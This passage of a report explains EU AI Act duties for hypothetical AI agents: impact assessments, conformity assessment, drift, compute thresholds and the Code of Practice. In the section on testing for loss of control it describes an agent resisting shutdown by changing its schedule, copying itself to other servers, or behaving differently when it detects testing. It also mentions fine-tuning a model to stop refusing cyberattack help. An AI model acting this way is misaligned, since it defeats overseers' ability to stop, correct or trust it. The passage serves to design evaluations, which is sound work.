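The right under Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and EU or national law can restrict it. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but the right will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk classification applies. The exemption for older systems may also cover Article 86, so an applicant rejected in 2029 by an unchanged 2027 version of Agent A might have to rely on data protection law.

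### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess in advance how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out two groups:

- Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must do so for any Annex III system except one for critical infrastructure.
- Any deployer must do so if it uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

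A town hall that uses Agent A therefore needs an assessment, but a furniture manufacturer that uses the same agent does not. A private bank needs one for an agent that assesses mortgage applicants but not for the agent that ranks its own job applicants. Those job applicants face the same risk as the town hall's, so the requirement depends more on who deploys the agent than on the harm it could cause.

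The Commission published a draft template for the assessment on 16 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that its questions follow the six elements of Article 27(1). For a town hall using Agent A, the answers might begin like this:

| What the deployer must describe | The town hall's answer |
|---|---|
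| How the system fits into its work | Agent A ranks applicants for office jobs, and two recruiters decide |
| How long and how often it will use the system | From January 2028, for about 20 vacancies a year |
| Who is likely to be affected | Applicants, including people with disabilities or foreign degrees |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Unread certificates, or low scores for career breaks |
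| How people will oversee the system | A recruiter opens each CV before approving a rejection |
| What happens if the harm occurs | The town hall stops using the agent, ranks the applicants by hand and handles complaints through a named official |

The template comes with a draft explanatory notice on who must do the assessment and when. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and it invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission will offer it as an online tool.

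The deployer does the assessment before first using the system and updates it when something relevant changes. In similar cases, the deployer can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one from the provider. The Omnibus also lets deployers refer to a data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already covers a point. This will save the town hall some writing, but the copied parts may deal mainly with matters such as how long it stores CVs, with very little on who fails to get a job.

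Finally, the deployer sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment, and it doesn't forbid the town hall from going ahead if the risks look serious. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer group CECU, criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

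Many deployers will also find the questions hard to answer. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and AI experts in several member states, and found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. FRA also contributed to the template, which should help because it turns a vague duty into specific questions. The town hall will still need someone who knows, for example, that an agent may disadvantage women by giving low scores for career breaks, even if it doesn't use an applicant's sex.

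## Approval before release and changes afterwards

No authority has to approve Agent A before its firm sells it. The firm itself assesses the agent, declares that it complies and registers it. If the firm later makes a change to the agent that it did not foresee in this assessment, it may have to repeat the assessment.

### The steps before the first sale

1. The firm writes the technical documentation. This covers the agent's purpose, design and test results, any changes the firm already plans, and its plan for monitoring the agent after release.
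2. It carries out the conformity assessment. Under the procedure called internal control, the firm checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 and that the agent meets the technical requirements. It also checks that it really developed the agent in the way the documentation describes.
3. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the agent's compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years.
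4. It adds the CE marking, the two letters familiar from toys and phone chargers. An online agent has no casing to print them on, so the firm shows a digital version that users can easily reach from the agent's screen.
5. It registers itself and the agent in an EU database, which is mostly public. A town hall that uses Agent A must register its use as well.

Articles 47 to 49 of the Act (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) require the declaration, the marking and the registration. The Omnibus did not postpone these articles, but they will have little effect before December 2027.

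### When a provider needs an outside body

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, use the internal control procedure. Agent A's firm can pay a consultant to review its work, but the Act gives the consultant's opinion no special status.

The exception is biometrics, where a provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. A call-centre AI agent that detects anger in customers' voices would need one today, because most of the standards are still drafts. In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found that no country had yet formally designated a notified body under the Act.

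AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own safety law. A toy manufacturer that wants to avoid an outside body must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements, according to the amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union. Bodies that already assess such products can assess the AI inside them too, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. (For some systems under the AI Office's supervision, the Commission arranges the outside assessment.)

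The obvious weakness of self-assessment is that Agent A's firm profits from a favourable result. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. With hardly any notified bodies or standards ready, requiring an outside check of every recruitment tool would probably have blocked sales altogether. Self-assessment is defensible for now, provided authorities check agents after release.

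### "Agentic AI" in Annex XIV

A notified body may assess only the types of AI it is designated to assess. The Omnibus added Annex XIV, a list of codes for these types. One code, AIH 0401, covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI".

An organisation that wants to become a notified body and assess the call-centre agent would apply for the emotion recognition code and a technology code such as AIH 0401, and would have to show that it has the expertise.

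The code does not define agentic AI, make any agent high-risk or require an outside assessment. It has no effect on Agent A, whose firm uses internal control.

The wording is also slightly unclear. Another code, AIH 0301, covers generative AI systems, including those built on general-purpose models. Nearly all current agents run on such models, so a literal reader could conclude that they fall under AIH 0301 and that AIH 0401 covers almost no agents. Lawmakers presumably wanted assessors who understand agents specifically, so a cautious organisation would apply for both codes.

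### Simpler paperwork for small firms and exempt systems

Once the Commission produces its short documentation form, Agent A's firm can use it. Notified bodies must accept the form from firms that need their assessment. The firm can't write its own shortened version.

A small or medium-sized firm may also simplify parts of its quality management system, which only microenterprises (fewer than ten staff) could do before the Omnibus. The firm must have no "partner" or "linked" enterprises, so Agent A's firm would normally lose this option if a software group bought 30% of it, even if it still had 60 staff. The Omnibus sets no deadline for the form or for the guidelines on the simplified system.

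Providers of systems exempt under Article 6(3), such as one that only books interviews, need no conformity assessment but must still register the system. The Commission wanted to abolish the registration requirement, but Nannini and colleagues report that the Parliament and the Council refused.

They shortened the entry instead. It still names the exception the provider relies on, but no longer summarizes the provider's reasons or lists the countries where the system is on sale. This saves providers little work, because they still have to write down their reasoning. It matters more to journalists and rejected applicants, who can no longer read the summary, and only authorities can demand the full assessment.

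### What counts as a substantial modification

A change after release is a substantial modification under Article 3(23) if the provider did not foresee it in the first conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs another assessment, even if only existing customers keep using it.

A provider can avoid repeat assessments by planning changes in advance, because changes planned in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined and documented the changes beforehand. The article doesn't mention changes that the provider makes by hand, such as installing a new model, but the definition of a substantial modification excludes those too if the provider planned them in the first assessment.

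It is less clear when a change "affects" compliance. Read literally, the word covers even an update that makes Agent A's ranking fairer. Schnurr traces the concept to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a change must create a new kind of hazard or raise the level of risk. A pure improvement would not count under that test. Recital 128, which the data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, points towards a lower threshold. Its examples are changes of operating system and software architecture, yet moving Agent A to a different operating system would hardly matter to any applicant.

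Under the Blue Guide, a provider that needs a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on parts that the change doesn't affect. Schnurr suggests that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications, as regulators have done for software in medical devices. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, and the Act sets no deadline for them.

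### Five changes to Agent A

Assume that the firm assessed Agent A in December 2027 and has sold it since January 2028.

| Change | Probably no new assessment | Probably a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The firm replaces the model | The new model passes tests that the firm set in advance | The new model scores older applicants lower, and the firm had no plan for a switch |
| It adds a tool | Text messages with interview reminders | Web searches about applicants |
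| It rewrites the prompt | Clearer wording, with the same test results | An instruction to mark down career breaks |
| The agent accumulates memory | It remembers when recruiters prefer to hold interviews | It remembers which applicants recruiters liked, with no limit on the effect |
| Its behaviour shifts without an edit | Scores vary within the range that the firm tested | Scores leave that range because of something in the agent |

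The documentation must describe planned changes in detail and explain how the system will stay compliant, so "we may update the model" should not be enough. The firm could write that it may switch to a newer version from the same supplier if the agent still loses a qualification from at most 1 in 200 CVs and still scores paired CVs alike. If the new model fails these tests, the firm has to keep the old one or do a new assessment.

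A new tool lets an agent combine its actions in new ways. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools can follow up to *kⁿ* different paths in *n* steps. With five tools and six steps, that is 15,625 paths, and a sixth tool raises the number to 46,656. Most of these are harmless or pointless, but the firm can't assume that its old tests cover the new combinations. The reminder tool may still need no new assessment if it can only send a fixed text to people who already have an interview. A web search brings in new data about applicants' private lives, so the firm would have to reassess the agent and check whether it breaks the ban on social scoring.

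Prompt edits are easy to overlook because they take a minute and change no code. But a new instruction to prefer "steady careers" could lead the agent to rank women who took parental leave lower, even though its official purpose stays the same. Schnurr lists revised prompts among the changes that can alter a system's risks. *Update Opacity*, a paper on how people keep track of changes in AI systems, also bases reassessment on an update's impact (*Update Opacity* (2026)). The firm should therefore store every version of the prompt and test each edit the same way it tests a new model.

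Memory is harder to classify because no employee decides on each change. Nannini and colleagues do not count adaptation within a single session as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw and tested it. But memory that lasts between sessions can gradually change how the agent works. If Agent A learns from recruiters' choices, the firm could set limits in advance, such as letting memory move a score by at most three points and having the agent erase it every three months. Erasing it would also help with data protection, since Spain's data protection authority expects strict retention periods for agents' memory.

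An agent's behaviour can also shift when neither the firm nor the agent has changed anything. If applicants start using AI to write their CVs, Agent A may no longer be able to tell the applicants apart. This is probably not a modification, because the definition requires a change to the system. The firm must still act, because Article 15 requires consistent accuracy throughout the agent's life. If the supplier updates the model on its own servers, however, the system has changed, even if the firm doesn't know.

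### Whether an agent that drifts can comply

Nannini and colleagues take four steps to their conclusion that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot meet the Act:

1. The conformity assessment covers the agent's behaviour within certain limits, and the provider must be able to show that the agent stays within them.
2. Agents built on language models vary from run to run even when nothing has changed.
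3. If the provider can't reconstruct which tools, memory and rules the agent had at a given moment, it can't distinguish this ordinary variation from a lasting shift.
4. It then can't know whether a substantial modification has happened, or show that it meets the requirements on logs, oversight, accuracy and monitoring.

They described this in April 2026 as the current legal position, before the Omnibus postponed the requirements.

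They also see a deeper mismatch with EU product law. The Blue Guide's test suits a software update that arrives on a particular day, whereas drift has no specific date and involves no new release. The lack of a new release is a smaller problem than they suggest, because Article 43(4) requires a new assessment even if the provider doesn't distribute the modified system any further. The lack of a date is a real difficulty, because the provider has to decide on which day a slow change became substantial.

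A provider could respond by declaring in advance how far the agent may change. Schnurr accepts that learning after release can fall outside the rules on substantial modification if the provider anticipated and assessed it and it stays within the limits of the risk assessment. Nannini and colleagues call it an open legal question whether a provider has "foreseen" drift when it knows the limits of the drift but not the path it will take. The provider probably has foreseen it if it tested the agent at those limits and found that it still complied. A firm that has tested Agent A with three points added or taken away knows the largest effect memory can have on any applicant's score. Such a limit is much harder to set for an agent that can invent new ways of combining its tools.

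Another reply relies on versioning. If the firm fixes the model version and saves the prompt, tool list and memory every night, it can rerun an old application and see what has changed. Nannini and colleagues include such snapshots in their own minimum measures. But this works only if the supplier keeps the old model available, and the firm can't tell from a snapshot whether a difference matters.

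Monitoring could show whether it matters, but small shifts are hard to detect. Suppose the firm tests Agent A on 400 new CVs each week and the agent normally makes a serious error on 5% of them. That averages 20 errors a week, but in most weeks the count would fall between about 12 and 28 by chance alone. A rise to 10% would stand out because it would produce around 40 errors, but a rise to 6% would add only four. The firm would need to test about 4,000 CVs to detect the smaller rise reliably.

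As with accuracy before release, an average can hide harm to a small group. If the error rate doubles for 40 CVs with foreign degrees, the expected total number of errors rises only from 20 to 22, so the firm would need to test that group separately, with more CVs.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a case of the same danger in a hospital. An outbreak brings in many older patients, so the provider of a triage system retrains it overnight for about a month and changes its fairness rules and explanations. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but doctors find that the explanations have become useless. Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same only if its function, its requirements and how well it meets them all stay the same. That is too strict for an agent whose results vary every day, unless the provider defines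 an acceptable range. But Ferrario is right that accuracy is only one of the things that must not get worse.

Ferrario also argues that the Act has no criterion of its own for when two copies count as one system. This could be a problem for Agent A if it has memory. After a year, 200 employers would have 200 agents that behave differently, and the firm would learn little about any of them by testing its own copy. The firm would have to test each employer's copy or keep the effect of memory very small.

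Nannini and colleagues are right about agents whose drift cannot be traced, but their conclusion covers fewer agents than it appears to. They concede that a provider need not have solved every problem before release, as long as it has identified the risks, documented how it reduces them and can detect when its measures fail. Agent A's firm can meet these conditions by fixing the model version and the list of tools, and by limiting or removing memory. Their conclusion is hard to avoid for a high-risk version of Agent B, which would have far more tools, tasks and possible paths, because they found no mature methods for testing such behaviour.

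### The plan for monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. The provider bases this on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so has to exist before the first sale. Agent A's plan might include the following:

| What the firm tracks | When it investigates |
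|---|---|
| Errors on 400 new test CVs each week | More than 28 errors |
| Each group's share of the shortlist, by employer | A gap that grows for two months in a row |
| Actions that the permission software refuses | A sudden rise |
| Rankings that recruiters correct | A sudden fall, which may mean that they have stopped checking |
| Notices from the model's supplier | Any new version |

The limit of 28 errors would cause a false alarm once or twice a year, which is acceptable in return for noticing a real problem early. The plan should also name the person who decides whether a change is a substantial modification, and require that person to record the reasons.

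The firm will depend on employers and suppliers for much of this data. Where relevant, it must also analyse how Agent A interacts with other AI systems. Nannini and colleagues note that the Act can't make an outside service cooperate if the agent found the service on its own while working, which is another reason to limit Agent A to a fixed list of tools.

The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let providers adapt their monitoring to their own organisation, although authorities will find differing plans harder to compare. Agent A's firm should write its plan before the guidance comes out, because it needs several months of test results to know how much the agent's scores normally vary.

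## Duties of the company that makes the underlying model

Since 2 August 2025, makers of general-purpose models, including Agent A's supplier and Agent B's company, have had their own duties under Chapter V of the Act. Article 53 sets basic duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds much heavier ones for models with systemic risk.

### The basic duties

Every provider must write two sets of documents, according to the European Commission's FAQ. The first is for authorities and covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider hands it over only when the AI Office asks, and national authorities must request it through the AI Office. The second is for companies that build on the model and covers its intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider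 must supply this set without being asked.

The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must use state-of-the-art technology to find and respect rights reservations, the notices publishers and artists use to keep their works out of AI training. It must publish a summary of the training content using the Commission's template. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it releases the model.

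The documents for companies that build on the model matter most to Agent A's firm. If they list poor reading of scanned pages as a weakness, the firm knows what to test first. The Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025) commits signatories to keeping this documentation up to date. It also commits them to answering further questions within 14 days if the firm needs the information to understand the model or comply with the Act.

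Providers of models released before August 2025 have a later deadline. They also don't have to retrain a model to undo past copyright problems if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any problems they leave uncorrected for this reason.

### What open-source providers can skip

The provider of an open-source model doesn't need to write either set of documents or appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing a model doesn't reveal what data it was trained on. The exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk.

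Many models that companies advertise as open would not qualify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence does not meet this requirement, nor does one that requires companies with very many users to sign a separate agreement. The licence may include reasonable safety restrictions. The model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use must all be public.

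The provider must not charge for the model either. The Commission counts it as charging if people can use the model only on the provider's website and must view paid advertisements there. The provider may still sell optional support.

If Agent A runs on a model that does qualify, Article 53 gives the agent's firm no right to the documents. The firm would have to rely on what the model's maker has published and on the written agreement that Article 25 requires for high-risk systems.

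### When a model counts as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model by whether it can competently do a wide range of tasks, which is hard to measure. The Commission therefore uses a rule of thumb: a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be general-purpose.

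For many language models, a short formula gives the approximate training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) used in training. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, with two to process the token and four to correct the parameters afterwards.

The amount of training data matters as much as the size of the model. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations, just under the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but is over the threshold, because its 36 trillion training tokens bring the total to 1.3 × 10^23 operations.

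### A fine-tuning example

A firm that trains somebody else's model further may become the provider of a new model. The Commission treats it as a sign of this if the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose Agent A runs on a model with 70 billion parameters, which its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens. Agent A's firm trains the model further on 200,000 old hiring decisions of about 2,000 tokens each. It goes through them three times, for a total of about 1.2 billion tokens.

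| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Threshold for the firm | One third of the original | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| The firm's fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 1.2 billion | 5.0 × 10^20 |

The fine-tuning uses about 1/4,000 of the threshold, so the firm does not become a model provider. To reach the threshold, it would have to fine-tune this model on 5 trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion hiring decisions.

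If the firm doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model. In the example, the threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10^22, still 66 times the compute the firm used. A firm planning to use much more compute should ask its supplier for the original figure, because the threshold is lower without it.

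A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the firm gets the full set of duties. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the threshold applies only to firms other than the original developer. If Agent B's company trains its own model further, the Commission considers it the same model, however much training the company adds.

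Compute is a poor indicator of some dangerous changes. For example, someone could use a tiny fraction of a powerful model's original training compute to train it to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider, because its underlying test is whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But someone relying on the one-third rule would not expect this, and the original company can't easily control what others do with weights it has published.

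### Presumed systemic risk above 10^25 operations

Suppose Agent B's company plans to train a model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will pass this threshold. The Commission expects companies to make the estimate before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve the computers in advance.

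The compute counted toward this threshold includes more than the main training run. If the company has a model write 100 practice tasks and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Under the Commission's general rule, the practice runs in which an agent learns to use a browser should also count, because they add to the model's capabilities. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count.

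The estimate may be off by up to 30%. A company could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. Providers near the threshold have to keep checking their figures during training.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is not among the most advanced, for example by submitting benchmark results. The Commission rejects the argument that safeguards make a model safe, because in its view the risk still exists and the provider has to keep managing it. The heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments.

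### Designating a model below the threshold

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data and number of users. The Commission says in its answer on agents that the level of autonomy and the use of tools can be decisive.

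Designation matters for agents because a model can become much more capable with no increase in its training compute, for example when it is given a command line and permission to work unattended.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, creates another gap. The small model's total does not include the compute that went into training the large one. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^24 operations to distil a model that can work for a day without supervision and break into computer networks as well as the best models can. The compute threshold misses it, but the Commission could designate it. (If the same company made both models, the Commission might not need to, because it treats later development by the original provider as part of the same model.)

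A provider has to notify the Commission only if its model meets the compute threshold, so the Commission may not learn of an efficient model that falls below it until thousands of businesses are using it. A designated provider has to comply as soon as the Commission informs it of the designation, and can ask for a review after six months if it has new reasons.

### What cheaper training does to the threshold

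A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models when large training runs become common, and it can miss dangerous ones when companies learn to get the same abilities from less compute.

Most of the political pressure has concerned the first problem. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that hundreds of models may pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold itself and made reviewing it a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI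 Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April it had not committed to an update.

Raising the threshold could make the second problem worse, because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold to 10^26, the presumption might no longer cover some of the most capable models.

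The existing threshold could also start to miss such capabilities fairly soon. How soon depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The table starts from a model that takes exactly 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

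The estimate of six times comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The others appear in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk. The figure of three comes from an older paper on models up to 2023, which the MIRI piece cites. The range from 16 to 60 comes from a newer analysis that also includes improvements made after the main training run and looks only at the models that reached each level with the least compute. These estimates don't measure exactly the same thing, but even the slowest implies that the threshold will last only about two years.

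The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. A model that can help with a serious cyberattack today may therefore no longer count as advanced in 2028, even though it will be just as able to help with one.

Compute is still a useful measure because a company knows it before training, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained. The Commission would do better to keep 10^25 floating-point operations as the trigger for notification, quickly release weaker models from the systemic-risk duties when their providers ask, and use designation for capable models trained with less compute. LexisNexis reports that the Commission made work on the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority for 2026, which is unfortunate because designation depends on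 them.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. It gives few details on how to do this, so the Code of Practice provides them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 interested parties contributed. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter to those with systemic risk. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, calls that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure frontier models.

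OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the European companies Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the copyright and documentation duties. As of January 2026, Meta had refused to sign, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties. As with the code on AI-generated content, they have to show by other means that they comply. They must report their measures to the AI Office and may get more requests for access to their models.

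### The Safety and Security chapter, applied to Agent B's model

If Agent B's company has signed, it first writes a framework explaining how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The framework must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that reaches the next level of risk. The company has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.

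The framework also has to name who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes between overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and providing assurance that the process works. In a large company, the executive who monitors the risks should not also run research or product development. For example, if the head of the Agent B product also monitored its risks, she would be checking her own launch plans.

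Next, the company identifies the risks. It must always consider four: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also looks for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or democracy. It then describes how each risk could happen. For Agent B, one scenario could be a criminal group running 500 copies of the agent to search for weaknesses in hospital networks.

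The company then tests the model. Suppose it succeeds in 6 out of 50 simulated attacks on a network, or 12%. An attacker can try more than once, and with five independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 47%. The chapter requires testers to match the skills and resources of the relevant attackers. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared the published practice of eight AI companies with this requirement. The methods it recorded included basing results on five attempts and setting flexible limits on how much text a model may use in cyber tests.

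After the tests, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have defined measurable risk levels in advance, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. If the next level starts at a 20% success rate and the model succeeds in 6 of 50 attempts (12%), its true rate could still be as high as about 24%. The chapter requires a safety margin for this uncertainty, so the company should run more tests or treat the model as if it had reached the next level. With 60 successes in 500 attempts, the upper limit would be about 15%, which is below the next level.

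If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It could filter requests, train the model to refuse some of them, or give only vetted customers access to the command line. It must also protect the model's weights from thieves, who could run the model without any of these safeguards.

Finally, the company writes a model report that justifies the release. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples from each evaluation, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company normally gives the report to the AI Office by the day of release. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company must update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

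### Where the chapter deals with agents

The chapter has no separate part on agents, but the European Commission lists passages that cover them.

| Passage | What it covers | Example for Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1 | Capabilities that can create risk, such as autonomy, long-term planning and computer use | It works through a week-long task on its own |
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Circumstances that can create risk, such as tools, weak oversight and contact with other AI systems | A customer turns off approval for each click |
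| Appendix 3.2 | Tests that match how people will use the model | The company tests it with a browser and an inbox, not only in a chat window |
| Measure 5.1 | Possible safeguards, including ways to identify agents | Agent B carries an identifier that other agents can check |

Appendix 3.2 is probably the most valuable of these. A model that gives harmless answers in a chat may behave differently when it can open files and send emails, so the test has to include those tools.

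Measure 5.1 is much weaker because it lists identification, special communication protocols and incident-monitoring tools only as examples of safeguards, and a company can choose others. A signatory could meet it without doing anything to make its agents recognisable to other companies' agents.

Giving an agent new tools can also trigger a new assessment. Suppose Agent B's company wants to let the agent make bank transfers. If this change materially undermines the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk, the company must complete the assessment and update the model report before customers get the feature. It must also monitor the model inside Agent B after release, because it sells the agent itself. Agent A's supplier can see much less of what its model does in other companies' products.

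### Testing for loss of control

The chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to new goals.

Agent B's company could test for this on an isolated copy of an office network. Testers would give the agent a long task and leave a message in the inbox saying that an administrator will shut the agent down in an hour. They would then see whether the agent keeps working normally, changes the shutdown schedule or tries to copy itself to another server. They would need to repeat the test with different tasks and messages.

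A good test result may mean little if the model realises that it is being tested. The chapter includes this in its definition of deception and requires the company to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk. The company could make the network more realistic, read the model's reasoning where it is visible, and compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. None of these methods is conclusive, so the safety margin should be larger for loss of control than for a capability that is easy to measure.

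The security rules treat AI models as possible insider threats, along with disgruntled employees and spies. The company must isolate its models so that they can't copy their own weights to an outside computer.

### Whether the system rests on self-declaration

No authority has to approve the model's release. Critics can fairly object that Agent B's company estimates its own compute, chooses its own risk levels, runs its own tests and concludes in its own report that the model may go on sale.

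The chapter does provide some outside checks. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too, and after release the company must give outside researchers free access, including to a version with few safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, or against employees who report risks to the authorities. The AI Office can also request information and test models itself. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk.

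Each of these checks has limits. A company that can't find qualified independent evaluators can go without them, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip them for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Any model released before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as one, even without a full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The public may see only a summary of the report, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

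The objection is therefore weakest for the test results, which outsiders can often repeat, and strongest for the risk levels. The Code contains no figure for judging between a company that stops at a 20% success rate in simulated attacks and one that stops at 60%. The AI Office receives every signatory's framework, so it could compare them and ask the second company to justify the difference, but that would need experienced staff. The chairs recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

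### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a powerful model for months without selling it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Uuk reports that the AI Office covered the automation of AI research in a presentation to the Act's advisory forum in November 2026.

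The Commission considers internal use of a model to be placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. For example, if Agent B's company used an unreleased model to answer customers' support requests, the model would legally be on the market, even though no customer could buy it.

The rules are less clear if the company uses the model only for research on its successor. Recital 97 allows no exemption for models with systemic risk, but recitals create no duties. The Act defines a provider as somebody who places a model on the market, so the company could argue that it is not yet a provider. The AI Office could reply that the research is essential to the company's future products, although the Commission's guidelines give no such example.

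Whether the rules apply to a model before its release may depend on how the company made it. If the company developed an internal model from one already on sale, the Commission regards the two as one model, and the duty to assess risks covers both. If the internal model comes from a new training run, the company has a stronger case that the rules do not apply until release.

That argument is harder to make for a company that plans to sell the model later. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run and expects providers to manage systemic risks from then on. Signatories to the Code also promise to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. But the model report is not due until release. Until then, the AI Office may have to rely on the notification, informal contacts and any plans for the next six months that the company disclosed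 in its reports on older models.

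## Reporting serious incidents

When an agent causes serious harm, both the maker of the underlying model and the provider of the agent may have to report it. Makers of models with systemic risk already have this duty. Providers of high-risk agents will have it in practice once the high-risk rules start.

| | Models with systemic risk (Article 55) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The model's provider | The system's provider |
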